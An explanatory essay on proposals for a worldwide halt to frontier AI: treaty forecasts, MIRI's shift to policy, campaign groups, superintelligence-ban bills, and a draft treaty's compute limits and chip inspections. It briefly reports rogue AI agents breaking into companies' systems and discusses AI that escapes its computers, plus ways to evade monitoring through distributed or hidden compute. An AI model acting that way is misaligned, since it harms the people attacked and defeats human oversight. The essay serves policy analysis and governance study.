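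| *AI singularity props*, March 2026 | The United States, China and possibly others restrict frontier research over extinction risk before 2027 | 6% |
| Plan A's authors, in 80,000 Hours, July 2026 | Plan A, or something like it, happens | 5–20% |

These numbers do not fit together well. An enforced moratorium is far harder to get than a treaty that only monitors AI, yet Manifold's 23% by the end of 2033 is close to what interpolating between Metaculus' figures for 2030 and 2035 would give. If both forecasts were right, almost any treaty the two countries signed would have to be a moratorium. Part of the mismatch may arise because a coalition without China could count under Manifold's rules, and because the forecasts were made eight months apart. But apparently only nine people had traded on the Manifold question, so its figure deserves little weight.

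The Metaculus forecast looks steadier. In October 2024 it showed 20% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 37% by 2040, and the figures were nearly the same nine months later. That stability doesn't make the forecast accurate, and both sets of figures predate the incidents of 2026.

Expert panels have provided less evidence. Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute ran a workshop with about 20 forecasters and specialists in AI and policy, who were pessimistic about an international treaty. On average, only five or six of them answered each question, and the organisers warned readers not to treat the results as fully authoritative.

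None of the questions in the table is about whether an agreement would last for decades, as Scher and colleagues think it might have to. A halt that began in 2032 and collapsed in 2034 would satisfy Manifold's criteria but might achieve very little. A halt long enough to matter must therefore be less likely than a halt of any length, and nobody seems to have published a forecast of how likely it is.

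The best-known advocates' estimates of a treaty's chances are also hard to find. Yudkowsky and Soares freely give odds for extinction but apparently not for a treaty, and the same is true of PauseAI and ControlAI, which campaign for a pause or a ban. MIRI's 2024 phrase "very unlikely to save us" comes closest, but it refers to whether policy would save us. That would require governments to agree to a halt, maintain it and end it safely, so the chance of agreement alone could be a good deal higher.

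MIRI's other statements from that year are similarly modest. In its newsletter, staff member Harlan Stewart qualified MIRI's new hope for an agreement between governments with the words "relatively speaking". One colleague disagreed with even that much emphasis on policy, writing in a footnote to MIRI's update that she expected more from influencing the AI companies and building scientific consensus than from substantial regulation in the next one to three years.

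Kokotajlo also has doubts about Plan A. He told 80,000 Hours that any major deal with China seemed unlikely, as did making the companies go much slower, and that making them publish their research was probably the least likely part. AI Futures Project presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction, but calls it "plausible enough to aim for". According to Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt the plan, so the 5–20% range is best read as an estimate from one point in time.

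Some readers doubt that the plan will reach the people who would have to carry it out. One contributor to the *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum found it too "out there" for anyone who spends their days on ordinary politics. Another replied that politicians' staff probably read such things, and that the plan's authors might gain influence as advisers.

### Why work on something that will probably fail?

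Suppose, with numbers invented for illustration, that governments have a 10% chance of agreeing to a halt. If they agree, the halt has a 50% chance of lasting long enough. If it does, people have a 60% chance of using the time well and solving alignment. The whole plan then has a 3% chance of working (0.10 × 0.50 × 0.60).

Someone who gives alignment a 1% chance without a halt will rank the halt first, even though they give the halt only a 3% chance of succeeding. Someone who gives alignment a 10% chance will rank technical work first. The two might still agree completely about governments.

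MIRI similarly argued for policy as the least unlikely plan it knew of. Plan A gives its proposal a 5–20% chance of happening, but recommends it because it considers the alternatives worse. Kokotajlo thinks that even if the plan happened, there would be about a 15% chance of total catastrophe. Together, these estimates imply a 4–17% chance that the plan happens and avoids catastrophe. Mowshowitz doesn't endorse Plan A but thinks it deserves serious work. He argues more generally that if the odds are against us, every path to a good outcome includes several things going unexpectedly well.

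The 3% figure depends heavily on its inputs. With chances of 5%, 40% and 50%, the plan would have a 1% chance of working, no better than the pessimist's odds without a halt. With 20%, 60% and 70%, the chance would be about 8%. Neither set of guesses is obviously unreasonable, and no evidence available now could settle which is closer. Such a calculation therefore gives only weak support for ranking a halt first.

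The comparison is also oversimplified, because people can pursue both plans. If governments never agree, alignment researchers might still succeed. For the person who gives the researchers a 1% chance, the total chance of success is 3% plus 90% of 1%, or 3.9%. For the person who gives them 10%, it is 12%.

Even the more optimistic person should want governments to agree, because agreement would raise the chance of success in this example to 50% × 60%, or 30%, three times the chance without a halt. Someone who thinks technical work has better prospects has a reason to do that work, but not to oppose a treaty, unless the treaty would do some other harm.

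What to work on depends on how much difference the work would make. For the pessimist, raising the chance of agreement from 10% to 11% adds about 0.3 percentage points to the total, while raising the chance of alignment without a halt from 1% to 2% adds 0.9. Political work is therefore the better use of their time only if the same effort raises the chance of agreement by at least three times as much as it would raise the chance of alignment. MIRI could argue that it does, since its public warnings had gone better than it expected while its alignment research had largely failed. But that argument depends on how much MIRI's work can change, which the 3% figure alone doesn't show.

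In their 2025 report for MIRI, Barnett and Scher considered four futures and preferred the one they call "Off Switch and Halt". On the interpretation in *We Need Breadth-First AI Safety Plans*, they preferred it because it depends on the fewest conditions and could succeed in several ways. Needing few conditions is a good sign only if none of them is much harder to meet than the rest. A plan with four independent conditions, each 90% likely, has a 66% chance of working, far better than a plan with a single condition that is 10% likely. A halt requires rival governments to agree, which could be harder than meeting all of another plan's conditions.

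MIRI proposed the "off switch" in 2024 as the best aim if there was too little political will for a moratorium. Governments would put in place the laws and technology needed to shut down a dangerous project, or the whole field, if they later decided to. MIRI also hoped that early policy work would give governments something to build on after a serious but survivable disaster. Leaders who had prepared could act sooner after changing their minds than the leaders in most of Kokotajlo's games, who acted too late.

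Kokotajlo has moved towards smaller first steps. He told 80,000 Hours that he wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first and then asking China to do the same. He considers this more plausible and a better strategy, because China would have more reason to take the offer seriously and American companies would slow down in the meantime. His group's list of early measures includes tracking chips, protecting whistleblowers and limiting the share of compute that companies can use for research. Congress could pass all of these without deciding whether to support a halt.

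## How MIRI and the campaign groups turned to governments

According to MIRI's January 2024 strategy update, Yudkowsky and two others founded the organization in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible, assuming that a more intelligent machine would also be more moral. Yudkowsky soon decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 MIRI turned to alignment. It did not make governments its main audience for another twenty years. By then its leaders had given up on their favourite research project, and one of them had argued publicly that governments would fail too.

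### The research that failed

In 2017 MIRI began a new line of research, most of it unpublished. It wanted to find a way to build AI without the usual kind of training, so that people could understand the result well enough to align it. In *2020 updates and strategy*, published that December, Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that the project had "largely failed". He wasn't sure whether the theory was wrong, his team had carried it out badly or the problem was too hard, but the work was going too slowly for the time he thought was left.

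One team's failure with one unusual approach is weak evidence about whether anyone can solve alignment. MIRI's leaders gave it more weight because they had been more excited about this project than about any other, and they remained pessimistic about most of what other researchers proposed. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue parts of the project or looked for new ideas. MIRI said it might next host a variety of approaches, commit to an entirely new one, or reuse what it had learned. All three options were for more alignment research rather than lobbying governments.

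### Despair about both

The search for a better plan went badly. In late 2021 Yudkowsky wrote that he could see no way out "through hard work alone", and that people could only hope for a miracle and prepare to take advantage of it. His "death with dignity" post followed in April 2022. A colleague later explained, with Yudkowsky's and Soares's approval, that the title was a joke but nearly all the rest was serious. Yudkowsky wanted people to keep working on the problem without pretending the odds were good or doing anything unethical out of desperation.

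One reader of the post decided to start working on alignment after realising that the experts had no solution. Others found the post demoralising. Two years later, a commenter on MIRI's strategy update complained that MIRI had discouraged young people who might have solved the problem. Another commenter replied that people should do what they think will work, and not pretend to have hope to keep others trying.

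MIRI despaired at how little progress it saw on alignment, but until 2023 it still had much more hope in a technical solution than in a treaty, which seemed so obviously difficult to get and enforce. If one team could align a system well enough to do a few specific tasks, the team could use it to stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. That plan needed only one success, by people who already took the danger seriously, whereas a treaty needed many governments to succeed, and Soares had a specific reason to doubt they would.

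### Soares's argument from gain-of-function research

Gain-of-function research gives viruses and other pathogens new abilities, such as spreading more easily, usually so that scientists can study how a pandemic might start. An accident could start one. Early in 2021 Soares advised people who worried about AI to try to improve government policy on such risks, because it would be a practice run. In October 2022 he judged that the practice run had failed, and he drew a conclusion about AI. His argument has five steps:

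1. COVID gave governments a very clear warning about pandemics. It killed millions of people and cost trillions of dollars.
2. After that, banning gain-of-function research should have been easy. Only a few scientists want to do it, governments often pay for it, and no large industry depends on it.
3. Governments didn't ban it. They went on funding it, despite a determined effort to persuade them to stop.
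4. Stopping AI would be much harder, because companies expect to make enormous amounts of money from it and the case for expecting a catastrophe is more abstract.
5. Governments that fail at an easy task after a clear warning will also fail at a harder one. Even a serious AI accident would therefore probably not bring about a halt.

The fifth step is the weakest. One reader disagreed with Soares, answering that a government is so large and varied that it can be good at one thing and bad at an easier one. COVID was only one case. Still, this reader was not optimistic, and suggested perhaps a 10% chance that governments would behave sensibly about AI, with the help of some warning shots.

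The reply would be stronger with examples of governments succeeding at something harder than a ban on gain-of-function research, and readers proposed several. Countries banned chemical weapons and the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. But chemical weapons are not much use against a modern army, and manufacturers found good substitutes for the ozone-depleting chemicals. One reader recalled the researcher Anders Sandberg concluding that things are easy to ban as long as nobody really wants them, which suggests that AI would be hard to ban because many people want it.

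Nuclear weapons are the best example, because many countries had strong reasons to want them and few have built them. But the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to keep the number small, could pressure their allies, and kept their own weapons. With superintelligence, the leading countries would have to give up something they were close to getting themselves.

Another reader hoped that politicians would take AI more seriously than pandemics because they see it as a matter of national security, and pointed out that Washington was already restricting China's access to technology. Politicians do seem to take AI more seriously for that reason, but a politician who sees AI that way may well want more of it. Washington imposed those restrictions to stay ahead of China.

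Soares had considered two replies. The first was that governments might only need to do something small, such as not breaking up a company just before it solved alignment. People who want a worldwide halt can't use this reply, because a halt would require much more of governments. The second was that the people giving sensible advice might be more senior by the time it mattered. Soares had some sympathy for this, but wanted to know why they would have so much more influence in 2041 than in 2021.

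His third step looks a little less secure now. In May 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a stricter policy. The order falls far short of the global ban Soares had in mind, and it came five years after the pandemic began, but a government did eventually act on a warning it had seemed to ignore. If superintelligence is only a few years away, a five-year delay might be as bad as doing nothing.

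### What changed MIRI's mind

In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems. Yudkowsky replied in *TIME* that six months was far too short and that making superintelligence safe could easily take thirty years. He wanted a worldwide moratorium with no exceptions for governments or armies, a limit on training compute that would fall as methods improved, and a willingness to bomb a rogue data centre. He did not predict that any of this would happen, and wrote that if it did, he and his partner would tell each other it was a miracle.

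But he reported a "tiny flash of hope". Friends had told him that when people outside the industry first heard that AI might kill everyone, they often said that perhaps nobody should build it. He thought this reaction was saner than most of those he had seen in twenty years of trying to get people in the industry to take the danger seriously.

The year brought more surprises, which MIRI lists as its reasons for turning to policy:

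- The article was *TIME*'s most visited page for a week. The public and policymakers responded to it, and to a podcast interview Yudkowsky had given in February, more reasonably than MIRI expected.
- Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most eminent AI researchers, spoke publicly about the danger.
- The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, with hundreds of others, signed a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.
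- Chuck Schumer, then leader of the Senate, opened a forum on AI by asking everyone there for their probability of doom. Senators and their staff took notes.

Meanwhile OpenAI's new models were better than some at MIRI had expected, which suggested that there was even less time for alignment research.

The new evidence counters part of Soares's argument. He had worried that the case for catastrophe was too abstract, but ordinary people and some senators grasped it quickly. The evidence doesn't show that governments would defy an industry with so much money at stake, and the industry has grown much richer since. It also doesn't address his fifth step. In 2021 politicians had just lived through a pandemic and didn't need convincing that pandemics were bad, but they still left gain-of-function research alone. If governments can believe in a danger and do nothing about it, a rise in belief is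 only weak evidence that they will act. The statement that the company heads signed ranked AI alongside pandemics, the risk that Soares thought governments had mishandled.

Events in Congress since then support his side. In April 2026, more than two years after Schumer's guests gave their probabilities of doom, Senator Bernie Sanders held a public forum on the danger from AI. MIRI's *Announcing* (2026) reports that he said "unequivocally" that the Senate had had "no serious discussion about this existential threat".

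MIRI could accept most of this and still defend its decision, because it thought policy was unlikely to work but less unlikely than the alternatives. But its strategy update doesn't mention gain-of-function research, so readers cannot tell which of the five steps, if any, its leaders would now reject.

### Telling politicians everything

In May 2024 MIRI explained how it planned to persuade legislators. They usually get things done by compromising, and MIRI feared they would compromise on AI until the law was too weak to save anyone. It believed they would pass and enforce strong enough laws "if and only if" they understood that misaligned superintelligence would kill everyone, including their own children. So it rejected advice to sound moderate. It wrote that other groups were already doing that, and that many of their staff privately agreed with MIRI.

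MIRI most wanted to reach policymakers, their staff and their advisers, particularly advisers with national security experience. It also wanted to reach voters. It did not expect to convince most recognised AI experts, and didn't think it had to. But it kept talking to technical people because they were best able to find mistakes in its arguments. It left others to organise protests and to demonstrate frightening AI abilities. It also hoped to find a spokesperson other than Yudkowsky, who had little time and energy to spare.

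This strategy is risky because it relies on the words "if and only if". They imply that there is little point in winning over people who want a halt for some lesser reason, and if that is wrong, MIRI could put off useful allies by insisting on extinction as the reason. MIRI has since become more flexible about which concerns it starts with. In 2026 it launched AI StopWatch, a daily news service that also covers jobs, privacy and robots, in the hope that readers who come for those subjects will be more willing to hear about extinction.

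Lisa Thiergart, who according to Stewart managed MIRI's research, dissented from the change of direction in a footnote to the January 2024 update. She accepted that MIRI could help push for regulation in the short term, but thought that after that it was best at research and should hire more people for experimental work. She thought governments would need to know what to measure and where to set safety standards, and that someone outside the AI companies should help work that out. She also wanted MIRI to give strong technical arguments to government scientists, regulators and decision-makers at AI companies, instead of philosophical ones to the public.

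Her doubts about quick regulation were justified, at least about a halt. By late 2026 the heads of several AI companies had called for slower development, while no major government had banned superintelligence. This doesn't show that her plan would have worked better, since the executives spoke up after a run of alarming incidents, not because researchers had persuaded them. MIRI has also done some of what she asked for. Its Technical Governance Team studies how governments could monitor and stop dangerous AI work, and publishes its reasoning on details such as how much compute a treaty should allow.

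A commenter on a newsletter from MIRI (2024) raised a simpler objection. A pause is only useful if people do something with the time, so the commenter asked why MIRI would stop paying for research on the problems that must be solved before the pause could end. MIRI did keep a small amount of alignment research going. Its leaders could also answer that the research is worth little unless a halt comes first, and that Soares and Yudkowsky would rather leave the problem to smarter people. The objection is a good one for anyone who doesn't share that last view, because researchers need salaries as well as the extra time a halt would give them.

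### What if alignment starts to look easy?

Wei Dai, who had been arguing with MIRI since at least 2011, worried about its reputation. In a comment on the 2024 update, he wrote that MIRI could lose credibility if it told everyone alignment was extremely hard and researchers then appeared to make progress, even if that progress was an illusion most people couldn't see through. The loss could be so great that nobody would listen to MIRI's other warnings, and everyone else who wanted a pause might suffer by association. He thought MIRI had been overconfident in 2011 that it could solve alignment quickly, and that by 2024 it was probably overconfident in the other direction.

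Another commenter answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that if it turned out to be wrong, people should trust it less and trust whoever had been right. Someone replying on MIRI's behalf agreed, and added that MIRI didn't rest its whole case on the claim. Policymakers can easily check that nobody has solved alignment and that experts disagree about how to solve it, but checking that a solution is generations away is much harder, so MIRI has reason to lead with the first two points. That is a sensible way to talk to politicians, but they hear a more modest message than what MIRI's leaders believe.

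Dai's scenario hasn't happened so far. The news in 2026 has been about AI agents breaking into other companies' systems, which makes MIRI look better. The opposite kind of news would do the most damage to groups that have made the strongest claims.

### The governance team and the book

The Technical Governance Team gave MIRI something specific to ask for when Scher and colleagues published their draft treaty in November 2025. The team has also supported smaller measures. It took part in the working groups for the European Union's code of practice on AI, and it called a bill from Senators Hawley and Blumenthal on evaluating AI risks "an exciting step". Supporting these measures is consistent with wanting a halt, though harder to reconcile with MIRI's fear of compromise.

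*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came out in September 2025. In an appeal for donations that December, MIRI listed admirers of the book, including a retired three-star general, the economist Ben Bernanke, Steve Bannon and Whoopi Goldberg. Several members of Congress told MIRI that the book had influenced their thinking. Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, testified to a committee of the Canadian House of Commons, and Scher spoke to a scientific board that advises the head of the United Nations. MIRI thought it was too early to judge the book's effect and acknowledged that world leaders were still far from coordinating a response.

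Critics replied to the appeal, and one quoted Clara Collier's review in *Asterisk* magazine. Collier pointed out that Yudkowsky had once doubted that neural networks would achieve much. They turned out to be the technology that mattered, yet she found that he and Soares had come to "the exact same conclusions they always have". Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee, answered that, as he understood Yudkowsky's view, the conclusion had never depended on the technology. He wrote that any system able to do what people most want from AI would be very hard to make safe, and harder still if nobody understood its parts.

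Sabien's answer is coherent, but if the argument holds for every technology, twenty years of discoveries about how AI works can do little to confirm or refute it. Another critic noticed that Sabien had defended the claim that superintelligence would be hard to make safe, whereas the book claims that it would almost certainly kill everyone. Someone could accept the first claim and still think that people had a fair chance of survival.

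Another commenter wanted a list of past projects with their costs and results. Sabien answered that MIRI tries many odd things, each with a small chance of success, and that donors who want measurable results should probably give elsewhere. This makes MIRI's political work hard to assess from outside, though its budget is easier to follow. MIRI spent $7.7 million in 2020, when it was mainly a research institute, and about $7.1 million in 2025. For 2026 it planned to spend around $8 million: $3.2 million on outreach, $2.3 million on research (largely about governance) and the rest on running costs.

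In the first half of 2026, in an article for *The Hill*, a newspaper widely read in Congress, MIRI called on the American government to lead a global halt. Soares appeared on a panel chaired by the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, who said at the end that he supported a treaty to ban superintelligence. MIRI also collected statements by Chinese officials that suggested an interest in international rules. In the autumn, MIRI published a policy statement by Scher that Bourgon, Soares and Yudkowsky endorsed, so its leaders have stayed with the strategy they chose in 2023.

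### Three groups that began as campaigns

Other groups were already campaigning for a halt while MIRI was still learning how to campaign. PauseAI started in the Netherlands in 2023. ControlAI, led by Andrea Miotti, grew out of Conjecture, a London AI safety company where he used to work on policy. Stop AI is a small protest group in the San Francisco Bay Area. All three want governments to intervene, but for different reasons.

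| Group | What it wants | Why |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | A worldwide halt to frontier AI development, until people understand such systems far better | Nobody will solve alignment in time |
| ControlAI | A ban on superintelligence that leaves other AI alone | No human could control it, and leading scientists and company heads have warned of extinction |
| PauseAI | A treaty that pauses training of the most powerful general systems, until developers can make them safe and the public has a say | There is a serious risk of extinction |
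| Stop AI | A permanent ban | Nobody can prove that such a system would stay safe forever |

PauseAI hopes to win through public opinion. One of its organisers explained why in reply to Landau-Taylor's complaint that campaigners never say what the extra time is for. The organiser argued that a treaty needs inspectors, and countries will only agree to inspectors if they believe in the danger. Leaders will only act on that belief if voters understand AI, feel able to influence policy and can outweigh the companies' lobbyists. A society that managed all this would be better placed to deal with AI whatever it did next, so the organiser thinks much of the benefit would come from the campaign itself. This is a good answer to Landau-Taylor, but it is discouraging for anybody who thinks time is short, because the steps must happen in order and changing how a democracy works can take decades.

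ControlAI appeals directly to legislators. In 2024 it published a plan by Miotti and three co-authors, *A Narrow Path*. The plan proposes that governments prevent superintelligence for twenty years, build lasting international institutions, and only then develop transformative AI that people can control. In the meantime, governments would forbid AI systems that improve other AI systems or that can escape from the computers they run on. These rules would apply well before anyone reached superintelligence, and regulators would recognise an escaped system more easily than one cleverer than humanity.

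Stop AI relies on civil disobedience. Its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's offices, and the police have arrested some of them. Its argument resembles Yampolskiy's, so encouraging results from alignment researchers would not change its demand unless they amounted to a proof. The group has drawn attention to the issue, but its work has not led to a bill or treaty.

### Campaigning on uncertainty

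People can want a pause without thinking alignment is very hard. The PauseAI organiser objected that the word "doomer" suggests someone who expects humanity to fail, whereas many people who campaign for a pause believe only that AI could well kill everyone if nothing changes. The best-known open letter on the subject, from October 2025, calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that developers can build it safely and strong public support for doing so. A person could also sign it while thinking that scientists might reach such an agreement quite soon.

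Dai made the same case with numbers, putting the chance of doom from failed alignment at about 50%. Even if alignment succeeded, he saw another 50% chance of doom from other causes, counting any outcome that wasted most of humanity's potential. Together these imply a total of about 75% (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5). He thought this was more than enough to justify something like a pause, though he considered MIRI overconfident. Someone with much lower estimates could also support one, since few people would board an aeroplane with a 5% chance of crashing.

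An argument from uncertainty is easier to defend, and it protects campaigners from the loss of credibility that Dai feared. But it supports a smaller request, because someone who doesn't know how hard alignment is has good reason to slow down and find out, but not yet to stop for fifty years. They may also be satisfied with Amodei's plan for companies to go more slowly.

ControlAI rejects that plan. In *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*, an article for the British broadcaster LBC in September 2026, Miotti writes that slowing down "would do nothing" to reduce the threat of extinction. He argues for a ban mostly by citing the many scientists and company heads who have warned of extinction. Those warnings show that the risk is worth taking seriously, but not that extra time would be useless. Amodei, who has given such warnings himself, thinks an extra year or two could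 help a great deal. Miotti would need something like MIRI's view of alignment to justify his claim that slowing down would do nothing.

### What the campaigns can show

The campaigners' clearest results are in Britain. In August 2025 sixty British lawmakers signed a PauseAI letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking a safety promise. By the end of that year more than a hundred had backed ControlAI's call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. Neither was a call for a ban. Then on 8 September 2026 the MP Alex Sobel introduced what Miotti calls the world's first bill to prohibit superintelligence, which would also require Britain to lead the effort to get an international agreement. A week later, more than seventy MPs and peers, about one in twenty members of the two houses, had asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support it (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence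 ban, No 10 says no*). The government replied that a ban was not the right approach, and British bills rarely become law without the government's help.

American politicians acted at about the same time. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, links the bills in both countries to growing fear that AI systems will escape human control. ControlAI had spent months showing its own draft bill to congressional offices in both parties. Later in September, Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which goes further than ControlAI's draft. According to the press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence, with up to twenty years in prison for violations. It would also stop all advanced AI development until a new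 federal department had written safety rules, and would commit the United States to seeking international agreements.

It is hard to say how much credit the campaigners deserve. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, rogue AI agents had been in the news all summer, and Jacob Coxon had just resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building superintelligence believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. MIRI had hoped in 2024 that early policy work would give governments something to build on after an alarming event, and ControlAI's draft was work of that kind. But legislators might have written similar bills anyway.

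One objection to the American bill is that it covers too much. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) points out that, by the sponsors' own account, AI systems already in use have the traits that the bill would ban. The objection is strongest against the pause. According to Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, the pause would apply to any system trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4, released in 2023, at about twice that. ControlAI's narrower draft would avoid some of this difficulty, but it would still have to define superintelligence in terms that a court could apply.

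Congress could repeal even a permanent ban, which might suit MIRI, since it wants humanity to build superintelligence one day. In November 2026 the House and Senate versions of the ban were both still in committee, and they would expire unless they passed before the new Congress met in January. Democrats won both chambers, and Casar had said that his bill should be a priority for them if they did.

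The same elections showed that many voters dislike what AI companies are doing, though not necessarily for the campaigners' reasons. Landes reports that about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures on data centres ended in new restrictions. Those voters were mainly worried about electricity bills, noise and strain on local services. Campaigners can use this opposition, but a town that doesn't want a data centre nearby may not mind it being built elsewhere.

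Trump could also veto a ban, and Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override him. The day before Sanders and Casar announced their bill, he told the United Nations that his government would encourage superintelligence, "not rein it in". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* suggests he didn't know "superintelligence" had a specific meaning and preferred the word to "artificial intelligence". His vice-president, JD Vance, has told AI companies that if they are building Frankenstein, they should stop.

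## How a halt would be verified and enforced

The bills in London and Washington would each bind a single country. The most complete plan for binding all countries is the November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues. They believed it could prevent superintelligence if governments adopted it immediately, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. Suppose the United States and China both want a halt, whatever the chances, and need to make it work.

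### What members would agree to

The United States and China would lead a coalition that any country could join. They would be the first members of its Executive Council, which could act only unanimously. A technical body under the council would coordinate inspections and adjust the limits as AI changed. In an emergency, the body's director could tighten a limit immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

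The draft measures training by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Members would ban any run above 10²⁴ operations, slightly less than developers needed for models near the frontier in mid-2025. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about 3 × 10²⁴. For a run between 10²² and 10²⁴, a developer would have to show officials its code and data, use only techniques on an approved list, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Smaller runs would need no permission. People could keep using the 50 to 100 models that had passed the limit by mid-2025, but nobody could train them further with more than 10²³ operations.

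Inspectors cannot check chips they don't know about, so members would also have to declare their hardware. Anyone with more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips, or the equivalent in other chips, would have to keep them in a declared facility. Owners would still own the chips and could use them remotely. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect very few private individuals. Each country would update its register of chips every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any AI chips.

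Governments would register the largest clusters first, aiming to reach each one before it could finish a banned run. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could finish one in about 12 days, so it would have to be registered by day 10. A cluster of 100 would need about 117 days, so its deadline would be day 100. Registering clusters near the 16-chip limit could wait until the second year, although the draft's main text gives members only 120 days to find and consolidate everything above that limit.

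Inspectors would follow new chips from the factory to a declared facility, and any factory they could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. They would then check how owners used the chips, with cameras, measurements of electricity and network traffic, and repeat runs of declared work. They could also require slow cables between chips, because training in 2025 needed chips to exchange far more data than running a finished model did. If inspectors still couldn't tell what a group of chips was doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

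Members would also ban or closely monitor research that makes general AI systems more capable or cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. Work on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

To catch secret projects, the United States and China would rely on their own intelligence agencies as well as the coalition's inspectors. Members would promise not to hide anything from each other's satellites, and would offer asylum to whistleblowers. If the council had credible evidence about a site, it could order a surprise inspection, and the host country would have 24 hours to let the inspectors in.

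A country accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. The council could then order more monitoring, make the country give up chips, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could act alone, by sabotaging a project with a cyberattack, seizing its chips or bombing its data centre. That member would have to announce its target and what would make it stop, and the other members would promise not to retaliate.

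The council's need for unanimity weakens these rules where they matter most. The United States and China could each block a surprise inspection of its own territory or a finding that it had broken the agreement. A refusal would look suspicious, and the other country would still have its spies and satellites. But the coalition could not punish either of its two leaders, so enforcement against one would depend on what the other was willing to do.

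Countries outside the agreement could not buy AI chips or the machines that make them, though they might still rent monitored chips over the internet. They would also face the same threat of force as members. To leave, a member would have to give a year's notice and then surrender or disable its large clusters and chip-making equipment.

An earlier draft treaty, Miotti's (2023) *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, used the same 10²⁴ limit but left far more undecided. It would have regulated AI systems above 10²¹ operations and banned even possessing or using those above 10²⁴. Governments would have reported their own large concentrations of chips and left the creation of an enforcement agency to later negotiations. Miotti expected developers to find ways to train dangerous systems with less computation, so governments would have met at least once a year to review the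 limit. His draft had no article restricting research. Scher and colleagues added one, and the arithmetic of training shows why.

### Sixteen chips and five years

An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision the draft uses as its standard. In practice, a training run might get 40% of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴. Sixteen chips would then perform 6.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second and take about five years to reach 10²⁴ operations. Scher and colleagues estimate two years because they assume lower-precision arithmetic and better use of the chips. Either way, someone with an undeclared cluster just within the limit would need years to train a banned model.

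Better algorithms shorten the wait. If they keep cutting the computation needed to a third each year, the same 16 chips could match today's 10²⁴ run much sooner:

| Years of progress | Operations needed | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁴ | 5 years |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²³ | 20 months |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²³ | 7 months |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²² | 10 weeks |
| 4 | 1.2 × 10²² | 3 weeks |
| 5 | 4.1 × 10²¹ | 1 week |

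After a little over four years, the run would take fewer than 10²² operations, and a developer could do it legally without telling anyone. If governments kept lowering the limit, as Miotti proposed, by the fifth year they would have to stop a run that a single chip could finish in four months, which would mean monitoring individual chips worldwide. Scher and colleagues would rather stop the research that reduces the computation training needs.

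A research ban would probably not stop all algorithmic progress. Robi Rahman, a MIRI colleague of Scher and coauthors, corresponded with them and then assumed in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) that algorithms would still become 50% more efficient each year under the agreement. At that rate, the progress in the table would take between 13 and 14 years instead of five. After twenty years, training would need about 1/3,300 as much computation, and one chip could match today's 10²⁴ run in nine days. A ban that allowed this much progress would suit a ten-year halt far better than one of several decades, which Scher and colleagues think might be necessary.

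This calculation may be too pessimistic. Researchers might run out of easy improvements, especially if they could no longer test their ideas on large models. The limit of 10²⁴ operations is also cautious, well below anything known to be dangerous. If superintelligence needs a million times more computation than that, governments have much longer before a small cluster becomes a threat. But nobody knows how much it needs, or how long the limits would therefore remain safe.

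### Ordinary processors and scattered sites

A developer might try to avoid the rules on AI chips by training on ordinary processors. The draft addresses this by counting a cluster's total computing capacity, whatever its chips were designed for. If an ordinary processor did a hundredth of an H100's work, for example, 1,600 of them would match 16 H100s, and any larger cluster would have to be declared. Members would also need authorisation to sell advanced chips of any kind to countries outside the agreement.

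This closes the legal loophole but leaves a practical one. The world has far more ordinary processors than AI chips, and inspectors would not track them from the factory. Training on them is slow and expensive today, so the gap matters little at first, but it would matter more as algorithms improve.

A developer could also divide a training run among many small sites. Rahman's simulation suggests that this could break the 10²⁴ limit with less than $2 million of hardware, although the cost rises into the billions for runs a hundred times larger. The estimate for the smaller run is fairly credible, because developers have already published a distributed run about half that size. The estimates for larger runs extrapolate far from the results of small experiments.

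Such a run would be illegal under the draft, which treats chips working together as one cluster wherever they are, but it would be hard to detect. Rahman thinks monitoring internet traffic would probably fail, and recommends a register of chips, limits on the memory as well as the speed of unregistered clusters, rewards for whistleblowers and surprise inspections. Scher and colleagues' draft already limits memory, but they chose not to register every chip, partly because they expected few to be left over once governments had registered the large clusters. If $2 million of leftover chips is enough to break the main limit, the choice not to register them looks mistaken.

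### Hidden chips

Some chips would be hidden before the agreement began. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) examined eight proposals for controlling AI hardware in *How to Catch a GPU* and concluded that finding hidden chips is the part most likely to fail. They think governments could track new chips and monitor known ones, even under much lower limits. Finding a secret site gets harder as the site gets smaller.

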